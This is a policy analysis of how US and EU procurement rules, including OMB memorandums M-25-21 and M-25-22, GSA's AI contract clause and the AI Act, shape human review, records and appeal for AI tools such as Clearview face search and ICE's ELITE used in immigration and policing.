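# Government contract terms for AI used in immigration and law-enforcement decisions: human review, limits on sole reliance, records, notice, appeal and enforcement

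## How a government purchase of AI creates binding duties

Border, immigration and law-enforcement agencies buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Procurement, the process by which a public body picks a supplier and signs a contract, therefore determines what the software records, what the company discloses about its errors, whether the agency may test it and how the agency can end the contract, all before any officer uses it. A procurement clause is a term in such a contract that binds the vendor, the agency or both. Some safeguards are easy to write into a clause, but those that concern what an officer does after the software produces its answer are harder.

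The systems fall into five main kinds. Face recognition compares a photograph with a database of images and returns the most likely matches. Risk scoring turns data about a person into a number or grade, such as an estimate of how likely they are to miss a hearing. Skip tracing tools locate people by searching commercial and public records for their addresses, workplaces or associates. Case sorting assigns applications to queues for faster or closer examination. Report drafting turns notes or recorded speech into text for an officer to sign.

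US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, was running 12 AI applications across its enforcement systems by October 2026, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). A year earlier, its investigations arm had signed a $9.2 million contract with the face-search company Clearview AI (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*).

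### One purchase, from planning to renewal

A federal border agency might want to buy a face-search tool for twenty analysts. An analyst would upload a photograph, the software would return similar faces from the web, and the analyst would decide whether one of them is the person in question. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out how federal agencies should make such a purchase, from the first list of requirements to the closing of the contract. The director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued this memorandum, also known as M-25-22.

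During planning, the agency brings together staff from purchasing, privacy, law and civil rights. They list the tool's foreseeable uses and judge whether any is likely to count as high-impact AI, the federal category for uses that require minimum safeguards. Adding a safeguard costs least at this stage because no one has made a commitment or quoted a price.

The agency also tries out products, and it needs to read vendors' accuracy figures closely. In the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), issued for a Florida police purchase, Clearview claims better than 99% accuracy across all demographic groups. A footnote ties the figure to federal tests on visa, border, webcam and mugshot photographs. The footnote lists no test of searching pictures gathered from the web, which is the product on sale. An agency that wants to know how often the tool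 errs on its own grainy camera stills has to ask for that number or measure it.

A **solicitation** is the public request for offers. Vought tells agencies to disclose in it, when practicable, whether they expect a high-impact use, and to warn vendors what documentation they will have to provide. Competition gives agencies leverage, because a vendor that refuses to keep search logs can lose the sale to one that agrees.

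An agency can also buy AI without inviting bids. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) planned to buy fifteen Clearview licences. It announced in a public notice, *Facial Recognition Software Licenses* (2026), that it would negotiate only with Clearview and issue no solicitation. North Port also invited no bids, and gave rivals seven days to show that they could meet its specifications. Both buyers argued that only one supplier could do the job, which left them in a weak position to ask that supplier for anything extra.

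State and local buyers have another shortcut, cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and other governments adopt the resulting contract. This saves money and staff time, but the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) points out that it also locks many jurisdictions into the same terms, so any safeguard the first state omitted is missing for all of them.

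The **statement of work** is the part of the contract that sets out what the vendor must deliver and under what conditions. It can turn a general wish for oversight into a task with a format and a due date. Under CBP's *Statement of Work* (2026) for the Clearview licences, the company must send a spreadsheet on the first Monday of every month listing each user's name, email address, last login, number of logins and number of searches. The section on specific tasks covers database access, technical support, a check that the licences work, delivery of the login details and the supply of existing documents, but it includes no task concerning how an analyst should check a match.

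Vought prefers that agencies describe the results they want rather than the method, arguing that statements of work can impose needless limits. A review step fits that preference best if the agency words it as a result, requiring that no match leave the system until a named reviewer has accepted it.

To award the contract, the agency tests the offers as far as practicable, chooses one and signs. After that, the vendor must do what the contract and the law require, and an agency that wants more has to negotiate a change. For the CBP licences, only the contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government, can amend the contract. But the contracting officer's representative, who oversees the contract day to day, can approve changes to the monthly user report by email.

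According to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*, even after the contract is signed, Clearview may not process sensitive information on its own systems until it has an authority to operate, which follows an independent assessment of its security and privacy controls.

Under Vought's memorandum, the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the agency's own evaluations should use test data that the vendor cannot see. How much an agency can learn depends on what it specified months earlier. CBP's spreadsheet would show how many searches an analyst ran in a month, but not whose faces the analyst searched for or how many matches led to a stop. Biometric Update found the contract unclear on whether Clearview, CBP or both keep the queries and results.

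**Renewal.** A government can use each extension to add terms the first contract left out, and Vought's requirements also apply when an agency exercises an option on an older contract. North Port's order form lets the subscription renew without anyone rereading the terms. After the two-year term ends in September 2028, it renews automatically for one year at a time unless either side gives thirty days' notice.

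### Whom each layer of rules binds

A safeguard for the hypothetical tool could appear in any of six places, which differ in whom they bind and who can remove the safeguard.

| Layer | Who can change it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Whomever it names: agencies, officers, vendors |
| Government-wide policy | The president or a central office such as OMB | Agencies |
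| Agency policy | The agency's leadership | The agency's own officials |
| Standard clause | The body that issues the text | The vendor, and the agency where the clause gives it duties, once both have signed |
| Statement of work | The contracting officer and the vendor, by agreement | That vendor, for that purchase |
| Vendor's own terms | The vendor, subject to what the customer accepts | The customer, and sometimes each user |

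A statute is harder to undo than any other source of these duties, and only a statute can bind all the parties at once. The Privacy Act of 1974, for instance, requires federal agencies to publish a notice about any system of records from which they retrieve information by a person's name or other identifier. Congress could go much further. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a bill four members introduced in February 2026, would bar ICE and CBP officials from using face recognition at all.

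An OMB memorandum binds agencies, but it binds a vendor only when an agency writes its requirements into a contract. A new administration can also replace the memorandum, as Vought did with the 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

Agency policy applies to officers through orders, training and discipline, but the agency can rewrite it alone. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* quotes a weaker assurance, CBP's statement that it takes no enforcement action "based solely on the leads generated by this tool". The statement comes from the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) use-case inventory, the list of AI uses that federal agencies must publish each year. The entry describes the agency's own practice and does not put Clearview under any duty.

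Standard clauses save each buyer from drafting its own. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for much of the federal government, proposed one for AI. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI. That instruction is addressed to government staff, and the vendor becomes bound by the clause when it signs a contract containing it.

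The same is true of a class deviation, an approved departure from US acquisition regulations for a whole group of contracts, which agencies can use before formal rulemaking. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (*Class deviations*), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lets the heads of most civilian agencies or their delegates authorise one, and advises an agency that needs it permanently to propose a rule change. GSA (2026) told its buyers to follow its deviation texts instead of the codified regulation, and DHS has issued a deviation that covers all of its procurements. GSA issued the final version of its AI clause as a class deviation, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it remains policy until GSA rescinds or codifies it. An agency can add or withdraw a safeguard quickly this way.

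Vendors usually rely on other companies, and one that hosts the images or the search logs may have no contract with the government. Flow-down addresses this by requiring the main contractor to put the same clause into its subcontracts. Drafters choose how far the requirement extends. CBP's clause on sensitive information must go into all subcontracts, while Will reports that GSA's AI clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

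In a small purchase, the vendor's own terms may make up most of the contract. By signing the order form, North Port's police department would accept Clearview's terms of service, privacy policy and code of conduct for users. An older copy of that code, Clearview AI's *User Code of Conduct*, applies to everyone with a login as well as to the organisation. The vendor's terms can therefore bind individual officers, which a statement of work ordinarily does not. But the right to complain of a breach belongs to Clearview, which earns money from the account, and the order form makes a commander in the same police department responsible for overseeing users.

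### What the vendor controls and what the officer decides

The vendor designs the screen, decides what the software logs and writes the documentation, while the officer makes the stop or the arrest. A contract creates duties between the parties that sign it, and the officer does not sign it.

Suppose the border agency's contract requires a warning beside every match and a box where the analyst confirms having checked it. The vendor builds both. An analyst ticks the box without looking, and officers detain the wrong man. The vendor has still performed its contract in full. The agency could have promised in the contract that its analysts would check each match properly, but it would have made that promise to the vendor, who loses nothing when the agency breaks it. Binding the analyst requires either a statute or an agency policy that the agency is willing to enforce through discipline.

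A vendor's disclaimer can prompt users to look for more evidence, but it does not oblige anyone to find it. In August 2019, for example, Clearview's help desk sent a login email with a notice that search results were indicative and not definitive. The email is among the ICE records that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained and published (EPIC 2022).

Contracts can sometimes bring agency rules to bear on the vendor. The CBP statement of work obliges the contractor to follow current DHS policies on sensitive information, and this turns internal rules into contractual ones. The device suits data security because the vendor handles the data. It cannot do the same for an arrest. Most safeguards therefore need two duties, one on each side:

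| Safeguard | What a vendor can do | What only the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human review: a person who can reject the output checks it before it affects anyone | Build a review screen that holds a match until someone records a decision | Assign trained reviewers, give them time, and accept their rejections |
| Accuracy | Supply error rates and access for testing | Decide what error rate it can tolerate for a given use |
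| Corroboration: supporting evidence that does not derive from the AI output | Show the source page and date of each image | Find the independent evidence |
| Records | Log searches, results and software versions | Put the record in the case file and disclose it |
| Notice | Mark which cases involved the tool | Tell the person affected |
| Appeal | Preserve the original query and results | Hear the challenge and reverse the decision |

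The left-hand duties matter. An agency can order its analysts to open the original web page behind every match, but they cannot comply if the software drops the link. Good design can also partly constrain how staff use the system. Software that will not export a match until a second person has typed a reason is harder to abuse than software with a tick box, although the reason may still be a bad one.

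Existing contracts seldom do even this. In thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the Federation of American Scientists classed 77% of provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as dealing with transparency, and 2.4% as dealing with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a rough measure, since one well-drafted clause can matter more than fifty routine ones, but figures this low suggest that many buyers never raised these subjects.

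When an AI output passes through several companies before reaching an officer, a duty to verify it binds only the parties whose contracts or orders contain one. Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* describes an ICE contract with AI Solutions 87 for software that finds people's likely addresses and associates. The software produces leads but does not make arrest decisions. Those leads appear to go to case-management platforms and to targeting centres staffed by other contractors, and then to field offices. An address may therefore pass through two or three companies, each with its own contract, before an officer visits it.

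## Which purchases trigger the safeguards

Whether a US federal agency must write these safeguards into a contract depends largely on how it rates the tool. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued on 3 April 2025, defines high-impact AI and lists the safeguards it requires. M-25-22, OMB's purchasing memorandum of the same date, directs agencies to include those safeguards in their contracts. An agency that rates a tool below the high-impact threshold avoids most of these requirements, which is why the ratings DHS has given its own tools are in dispute.

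### The threshold in M-25-21

A use of AI is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a significant, material, binding or legal effect on rights or safety. To apply the test, an official identifies the output (such as a face match, an address or a score) and the decision or action that follows from it, then checks whether both conditions are met. If border analysts stop travellers mainly because a face-search tool returned a match, that use is high-impact. Because the test applies to each use of a product, the same software might not be high-impact if the agency used it only to remove duplicate photographs from an archive.

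OMB states that an AI use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and it counts AI that merely informs a decision as a source of risk. Under a footnote to the memorandum, however, AI can be part of a process that ends in a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself, provided its output is not a principal basis for that decision.

OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact. Four bear directly on policing and immigration:

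- in law enforcement, risk assessments about individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts, tracking of private vehicles over time in public, biometric identification such as face matching, facial reconstruction from genetic data, social media monitoring, digital forensics, cyber intrusions, monitoring of people's physical location, detection of weapons or violence, and determinations about sentencing, bail, parole, probation or pretrial detention;
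- risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek access to the United States, including for immigration, asylum, detention and travel approval;
- one-to-many biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, in which software compares one person with a whole database;
- translation, when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

The presumption is weaker than the long list suggests because it covers these uses only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which an agency would dispute. An official can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet that test without approval from anyone outside the agency, but must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer gives OMB the document on request.

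### Seven practices and three ways around them

For each high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency that cannot see the model or its code can query the service and study the answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. It includes comments from an independent reviewer and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
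3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train operators to interpret and act on the output of that particular tool.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

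The qualifiers leave agencies a good deal of discretion. The independent reviewer in the second practice also comes from inside the agency, and the only condition is that the reviewer did not help develop the AI. Still, OMB required agencies to document the practices by 3 April 2026 and to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

An agency can deploy AI in a sensitive area without all seven practices by one of three routes.

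| Route | Who decides | Ground | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination that a presumed use is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The use does not meet the definition | A summary and justification |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | Limited scale and duration, with a choice to opt out where possible | Nothing specific to the pilot |
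| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the power | The practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | A summary and justification |

A waiver exempts a use from one or more specific practices, but the use remains high-impact. The chief AI officer must base the waiver on a risk assessment of the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. A determination that a use is not high-impact removes all seven practices and requires neither the risk assessment nor the yearly certification. An agency that wants to avoid the practices therefore has good reason to dispute the high-impact rating before asking for a waiver.

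Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements. That exemption covers part of DHS, because its Office of Intelligence and Analysis belongs to the intelligence community. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* notes that the office's AI falls under a separate framework that does not require public disclosure.

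### What M-25-22 asks of buyers

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to contract options that agencies exercise after that date. It has two exclusions that matter for police and immigration work.

The memorandum excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product is excluded, an agency asks whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The memorandum doesn't cover ordinary word-processing software that suggests text, but it probably covers word-processing software used mainly for its AI functions. It plainly covers a face-search service, since the AI is what the agency is paying for. An officer who drafts a report using text suggestions in standard office software may therefore be using AI that the agency didn't buy under these rules.

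The other exclusion is for AI that a contractor uses incidentally, at its own option, when the contract neither directs nor requires it. For example, if ICE pays a company to find current addresses without specifying a method, and the company chooses to use AI, M-25-22 imposes no AI terms on the contract. Vought partly addresses this by having agencies consider whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose AI use. M-25-21, however, covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf, so an agency could have to follow the seven practices for a contractor's tool without having the contract terms it needs to do so.

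For covered purchases, the planning team's early judgment about high-impact use is provisional. The solicitation also discloses high-impact uses that are only reasonably likely to arise later in the contract, and it should require enough documentation to complete the impact assessment. Before choosing a winner, the agency reviews the offers again for new risks and for anything that would make M-25-21 hard to follow.

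That sequence requires expertise that agencies may lack. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that some officials complained of difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate proposals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell at which stage of a purchase a risk assessment belonged under the layers of guidance in place before these memorandums.

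The terms that M-25-22 requires at award differ in strength. Where applicable, contracts must cover data rights, privacy, protection against dependence on one vendor, compliance with the seven practices for high-impact uses, and the agency's right to monitor and evaluate the system. Vendors must allow enough access and time for independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must supervise them closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing, and it cannot stop the agency from disclosing the results internally. M-25-22 does not protect disclosure outside the agency, so a clause that kept the results from the public or from a defendant would not violate the memo.

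Other terms are optional. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors to correct unacceptable performance, and to meet performance standards before deploying a new version or else go back to the old one. He asks agencies only to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds a new AI feature. That notice could be the most useful term in the contract for an agency that rated a tool low-risk at purchase, because a later update might add face matching to a document search tool.

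After award, agencies must watch for emerging risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties and mitigate them as appropriate. Where practicable, they should also evaluate whether the system is still worth its cost and risk, and set criteria for retiring it. Most of these duties apply to every covered purchase, but the rating determines whether the contract must also provide for the seven practices. If the rating is low, the agency keeps its right to test the tool, but M-25-21 does not require it to write an impact assessment, train the operators or hear an appeal.

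The two memorandums word the threshold for high-impact AI differently. A footnote in M-25-22 defines it as AI whose output serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". Under the literal wording, a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a face match that counted equally with a witness statement would meet M-25-21's definition but not the footnote's.

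This difference in wording probably has no legal effect. The footnote gives the term the meaning it has in M-25-21, and it departs from that text elsewhere too, with "human life, well-being" in place of "human health and safety". It looks like a loose paraphrase rather than a second test. But a contracting officer who works only from the purchasing memorandum may apply the stricter wording and leave out contract terms that the agency will later need.

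### How DHS has rated its tools

*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the ratings for all 238 uses in the inventory DHS published in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives them for the active uses.

| Rating, January 2026 | All uses | Active uses |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not to be | 49 | 46 |
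| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 |
| Total | 238 | 205 |

DHS had 104 AI uses that it either rated high-impact or had to presume were high-impact, and it removed 49 of them from that category. Law enforcement accounted for 86 of DHS's 238 AI uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and DHS rated 35 of those 86 as high-impact.

The overall proportion has barely changed between administrations. Under the 2024 memorandum, which also used the words "a principal basis", DHS identified 39 of its 158 active uses as affecting rights or safety. That is about a quarter, the same proportion as 51 of 205.

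DHS dated its updated inventory 12 June 2026 and posted it in July, three months after OMB's deadline for the seven practices. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports more than 50 high-impact uses, after two downgrades, one upgrade and the retirement of three high-impact tools. Those changes bring January's total of 55 down to 51.

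CBP gave no reason for downgrading one tool, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, and erased the risk-management answers it had previously filled in. M-25-21 calls for a public summary and justification of each determination, so the entry falls short unless CBP published one elsewhere. DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers search with face recognition to detect visa fraud. The department described the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.

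ICE returned its licence-plate reader to pilot status, though DHS had listed the high-impact tool as operational since September 2025. The update gave no explanation and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". A pilot is exempt from the seven practices only if it is limited in scale and duration, and even then the agency must apply them where practicable.

DHS has not treated human involvement consistently. ICE's Hurricane Score, since retired, graded people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases proceeded outside detention. DHS rated the tool high-impact even though, according to its inventory, officers could weigh the score "along with many other factors". That rating fits the natural reading of "a principal basis", which allows for other grounds. In its entry for a social media search tool, CBP instead gives the assurance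 that the output "is not solely used for action or decision making", which leaves open whether the output is a principal basis for decisions.

Other agencies face the same choice. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. But OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, and ICE had rated its own résumé-screening tool high-impact seven months earlier.

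### The surveillance towers

The defence company Anduril makes the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which monitors stretches of the border by camera. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says it did not rate the system high-impact because the software "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise appears.

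Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents cannot scan the whole border and so depend on what the software flags and ignores. She argues that the alerts are a principal basis for sending out armed officers because they determine where the officers go, and that even an encounter that does not end in arrest can have a significant effect on a migrant. Just Security made a similar objection under the 2024 memorandum, when DHS exempted a similar CBP system because an agent reviewed its output before making any decision. It argued that the purpose of such a tool is to start a chain of events that ends in detention.

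DHS has a reasonable point about the last decision in that chain, the arrest. An alert does not identify anyone or establish that they broke the law, and an agent who looks at the image can usually tell a person from an animal. The grounds for an arrest come from what officers find when they arrive. But M-25-21 covers "decisions or actions", and the alert may be almost the only ground for the decision to send officers to a particular spot. The memorandum has no rule for dividing a chain of decisions into parts, so DHS can pick the decision in which the AI matters least. If OMB required agencies to rate the first action that affects a person, the tower would be much harder to exempt.

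DHS has classified as high-impact both the Hurricane Score and Mobile Fortify, the app ICE officers use to check faces and fingerprints in the field, so Froude overstates in writing that the department has declined to classify its AI-driven immigration enforcement tools that way. Her more general claim, that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it, depends on studies of how reviewers behave. The argument about the towers holds without that claim, because OMB's test applies the same way whether or not a person reviewed the output.

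### ELITE

ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) is an application that the data-analysis company Palantir built for ICE. It uses generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS presumed ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not, reasoning that its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that DHS says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do. ELITE kept its exempt rating in the June update.

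According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the tool lets an officer fill a map with potential deportation targets, open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for the person's address. The data come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) also cites an officer's sworn testimony indicating that ICE uses the tool to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many people with an immigration connection live. Hendrix objects that a tool for choosing which neighbourhoods to raid plainly has significant effects. DHS itself wrote in its inventory that the tool is meant to "build usable enforcement leads", which is more than tidying up addresses.

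Both descriptions could be accurate. M-25-21 applies to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", but not to a whole information system just because part of it uses AI. DHS can argue that the AI only reads addresses out of documents, and that the map and dossiers are ordinary database software. The word "reliant" weakens that argument. If the map plots addresses that the AI extracted, and officers choose an area because the map shows many targets there, their choice relies indirectly on the AI's output. How heavily it relies on that output depends on what share of the addresses comes from the AI and how the software calculates the confidence score. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public record lacks precise information about ELITE's data sources, accuracy and human-review safeguards.

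The case is simpler when ICE is looking for one person. ICE may have chosen that person on other grounds, but ELITE's address determines which home officers go to. If the address is wrong, the people who live there bear the consequences. The validation that DHS describes protects them only if officers check the address against another source. A high-impact rating would have required ICE to test how often the addresses are wrong before officers used them.

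It is also unclear which contract covers the tool. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ICE bought ELITE separately or added it to its existing Palantir work, which includes a case-management system and a sole-source contract for a platform called ImmigrationOS. If ICE added ELITE to a contract it had solicited before 30 September 2025, M-25-22 would apply only once ICE exercised an option after that date.

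### The European Union's list

The European Union sets its threshold by statute. The AI Act bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others such as chatbots, and leaves most other AI alone. The bans cover police use of live face recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for some serious cases. They also cover using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Like the OMB memorandums, the Act does not apply to national security uses.

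Its high-risk list for law enforcement includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and profiling during investigations. For migration, asylum and border control, it includes lie detectors, tools that assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk a traveller poses, tools that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks of travel documents. Remote biometric identification is listed separately. A surveillance tower that detects people at a border would therefore start on the list, however much an agent relies on its alerts.

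The Act also has an exemption that resembles DHS's reasoning. A listed system is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, checks decisions for departures from past patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It must also pose no significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Material influence is a lower threshold for triggering the safeguards than "a principal basis", because an output can materially influence a decision without being one of its main grounds.

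A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their location or movements. Extracting addresses from documents looks like a preparatory task, but scoring how likely a named person is to live at an address comes much closer to profiling. A European version of ELITE could lose the exemption because of this scoring, which DHS's explanation leaves out.

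The United States and the EU also differ in who rates a system. In the United States, the agency that wants to use the tool decides whether it is high-impact. Under the AI Act, a supplier that considers a listed system exempt must document why before putting it on the market, and a public regulator can overrule the supplier.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for the uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European police force or border agency that wants a supplier to meet the high-risk requirements has to write them into the contract.

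## What standard clauses and signed contracts say

OMB's memorandums describe what a contract for AI should achieve but leave the wording to agencies, and a standard clause can supply it. The most important such clause in the United States is 552.239-7001 of GSA's acquisition regulation, because many agencies, including DHS, can order software from contracts that GSA has already negotiated. GSA rewrote the clause twice in 2026, and the version that took effect on 19 October no longer covered ordinary face-matching or risk-scoring products.

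### How the GSA clause narrowed

The first draft, from March 2026, applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and used the broad definition of an AI system in a 2022 statute. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of long-term contracts for commercial products. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later Schedule update.

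GSA published a second draft on 17 June under a new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Its March draft had defined a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a generative model that answers users' prompts in natural language. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June version applied only where an LLM would process government data. In its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments until 3 August and left open whether a class deviation or a formal rule would follow.

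GSA's revised AI clause drew more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections. Palantir, which built ELITE for ICE, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA released the final text on 28 September in an update to the memo that collects its deviations. Will reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA does not expect to post marked-up comparisons, so readers have to work out exactly what a deviation changes. In the July version of the memo, *RGO-2026-01* (2026), GSA encourages them to compare the old and new regulations with AI tools.

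### Which tools fall inside it

The final GSA clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that carries out a series of steps by itself), an LLM-enabled document tool or something similar. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the LLM must also be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it. The clause automatically drops out of a contract if the vendor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems.

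Those conditions apply as follows to the kinds of tools that immigration and police agencies buy, assuming the agency orders through GSA.

| Product | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Face search that returns pictures | Covered | Outside, unless an LLM is a material feature |
| Risk score from a statistical model | Covered, if the model counts as AI under the statute | Outside |
| Case-sorting tool built on an LLM | Covered | Covered |
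| Software that drafts reports from recorded speech with an LLM | Covered | Covered |
| Address-finding service whose staff use an LLM internally | Covered, once the clause was in the contract | Outside, unless the contracting officer identifies the tool |

A face-search service converts a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored images and returns the closest pictures. It generates no language, so it isn't an LLM. Adding a chat assistant might bring the product under the clause, but the testing right that Will quotes refers to assessments "of the LLM", and the vendor could argue that it does not extend to the matching software.

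ELITE is a closer case because it uses generative AI to extract addresses from records. To explain why ELITE is not high-impact, DHS described that AI as a tool for tidying addresses. The same description would help Palantir argue that the AI is not a material feature, because it gives the AI a smaller role.

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, but GSA's final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. An officer who drafts reports with such a tool could therefore be using software that is subject to GSA's clause but not to the memorandum.

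Narrowing the clause to LLMs makes some sense for a rule about data, because agencies worry that a vendor will train its next model on their prompts, but the same worry applies to face search. An analyst who uploads a photograph gives the vendor someone's face and reveals that the agency is interested in that person. The final clause calls this second kind of information "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or what it is working on. Clearview's search logs would fit the idea well, except that the product has no LLM.

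GSA's regulation governs only GSA's contracts. If CBP or ICE signs its own contract with a vendor, that contract will include the clause only if the agency chooses to copy the text.

### Subcontractors

GSA changed the flow-down rule in each version. The March version made the main contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, whether or not it was a subcontractor. The June draft extended the duties to the LLM's whole supply chain, including developers who might have no part in the main contract. Nvidia replied that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes that position. It flows down to subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM. The main contractor must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors and be able to show this with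 attestations from them.

For a tool that finds people, the final rule covers the company that hosts the model and sees the officer's queries. It probably doesn't cover a data broker that sells address records to the main contractor and receives nothing from the government. An old address in the broker's records can send officers to the wrong house as easily as a model error can.

### Data, disclosure and documentation

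Most of the March draft concerned data. The government would own everything it put into the system and everything the system produced, including logs. The vendor could use this data only to perform the contract, could not train models on it, and would have to keep it separate from other customers' data. Vendor staff could view the data only when strictly necessary, and the vendor would have to log each instance and make it visible to the government.

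These terms mainly protect the agency, but government ownership of the logs could also help a person who disputes a decision, because the vendor could not withhold the record of a query as its own property. The final clause reduces that benefit by excluding the vendor's background data and third parties' proprietary data from the outputs that the government owns. If an LLM summarised a commercial address record, the agency would own the summary but not the original record.

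When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently erase the government's data, including copies, backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This is good for privacy, but immigration and criminal cases can outlast a software contract, and a query that nobody exported before the contract ended will be gone if a lawyer later asks for it. The March draft required vendors to supply export tools, so an agency can keep the records if it exports them in time.

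**Disclosure.** The March draft would have required the contractor to tell the contracting officer within thirty days of award about every AI system it used to perform the contract, and to give thirty days' notice before making a planned change to those systems or adding a new AI provider. This would have partly filled a gap in M-25-22, which imposes no terms on AI that a contractor uses incidentally. The gap remains because the final clause excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer identifies them.

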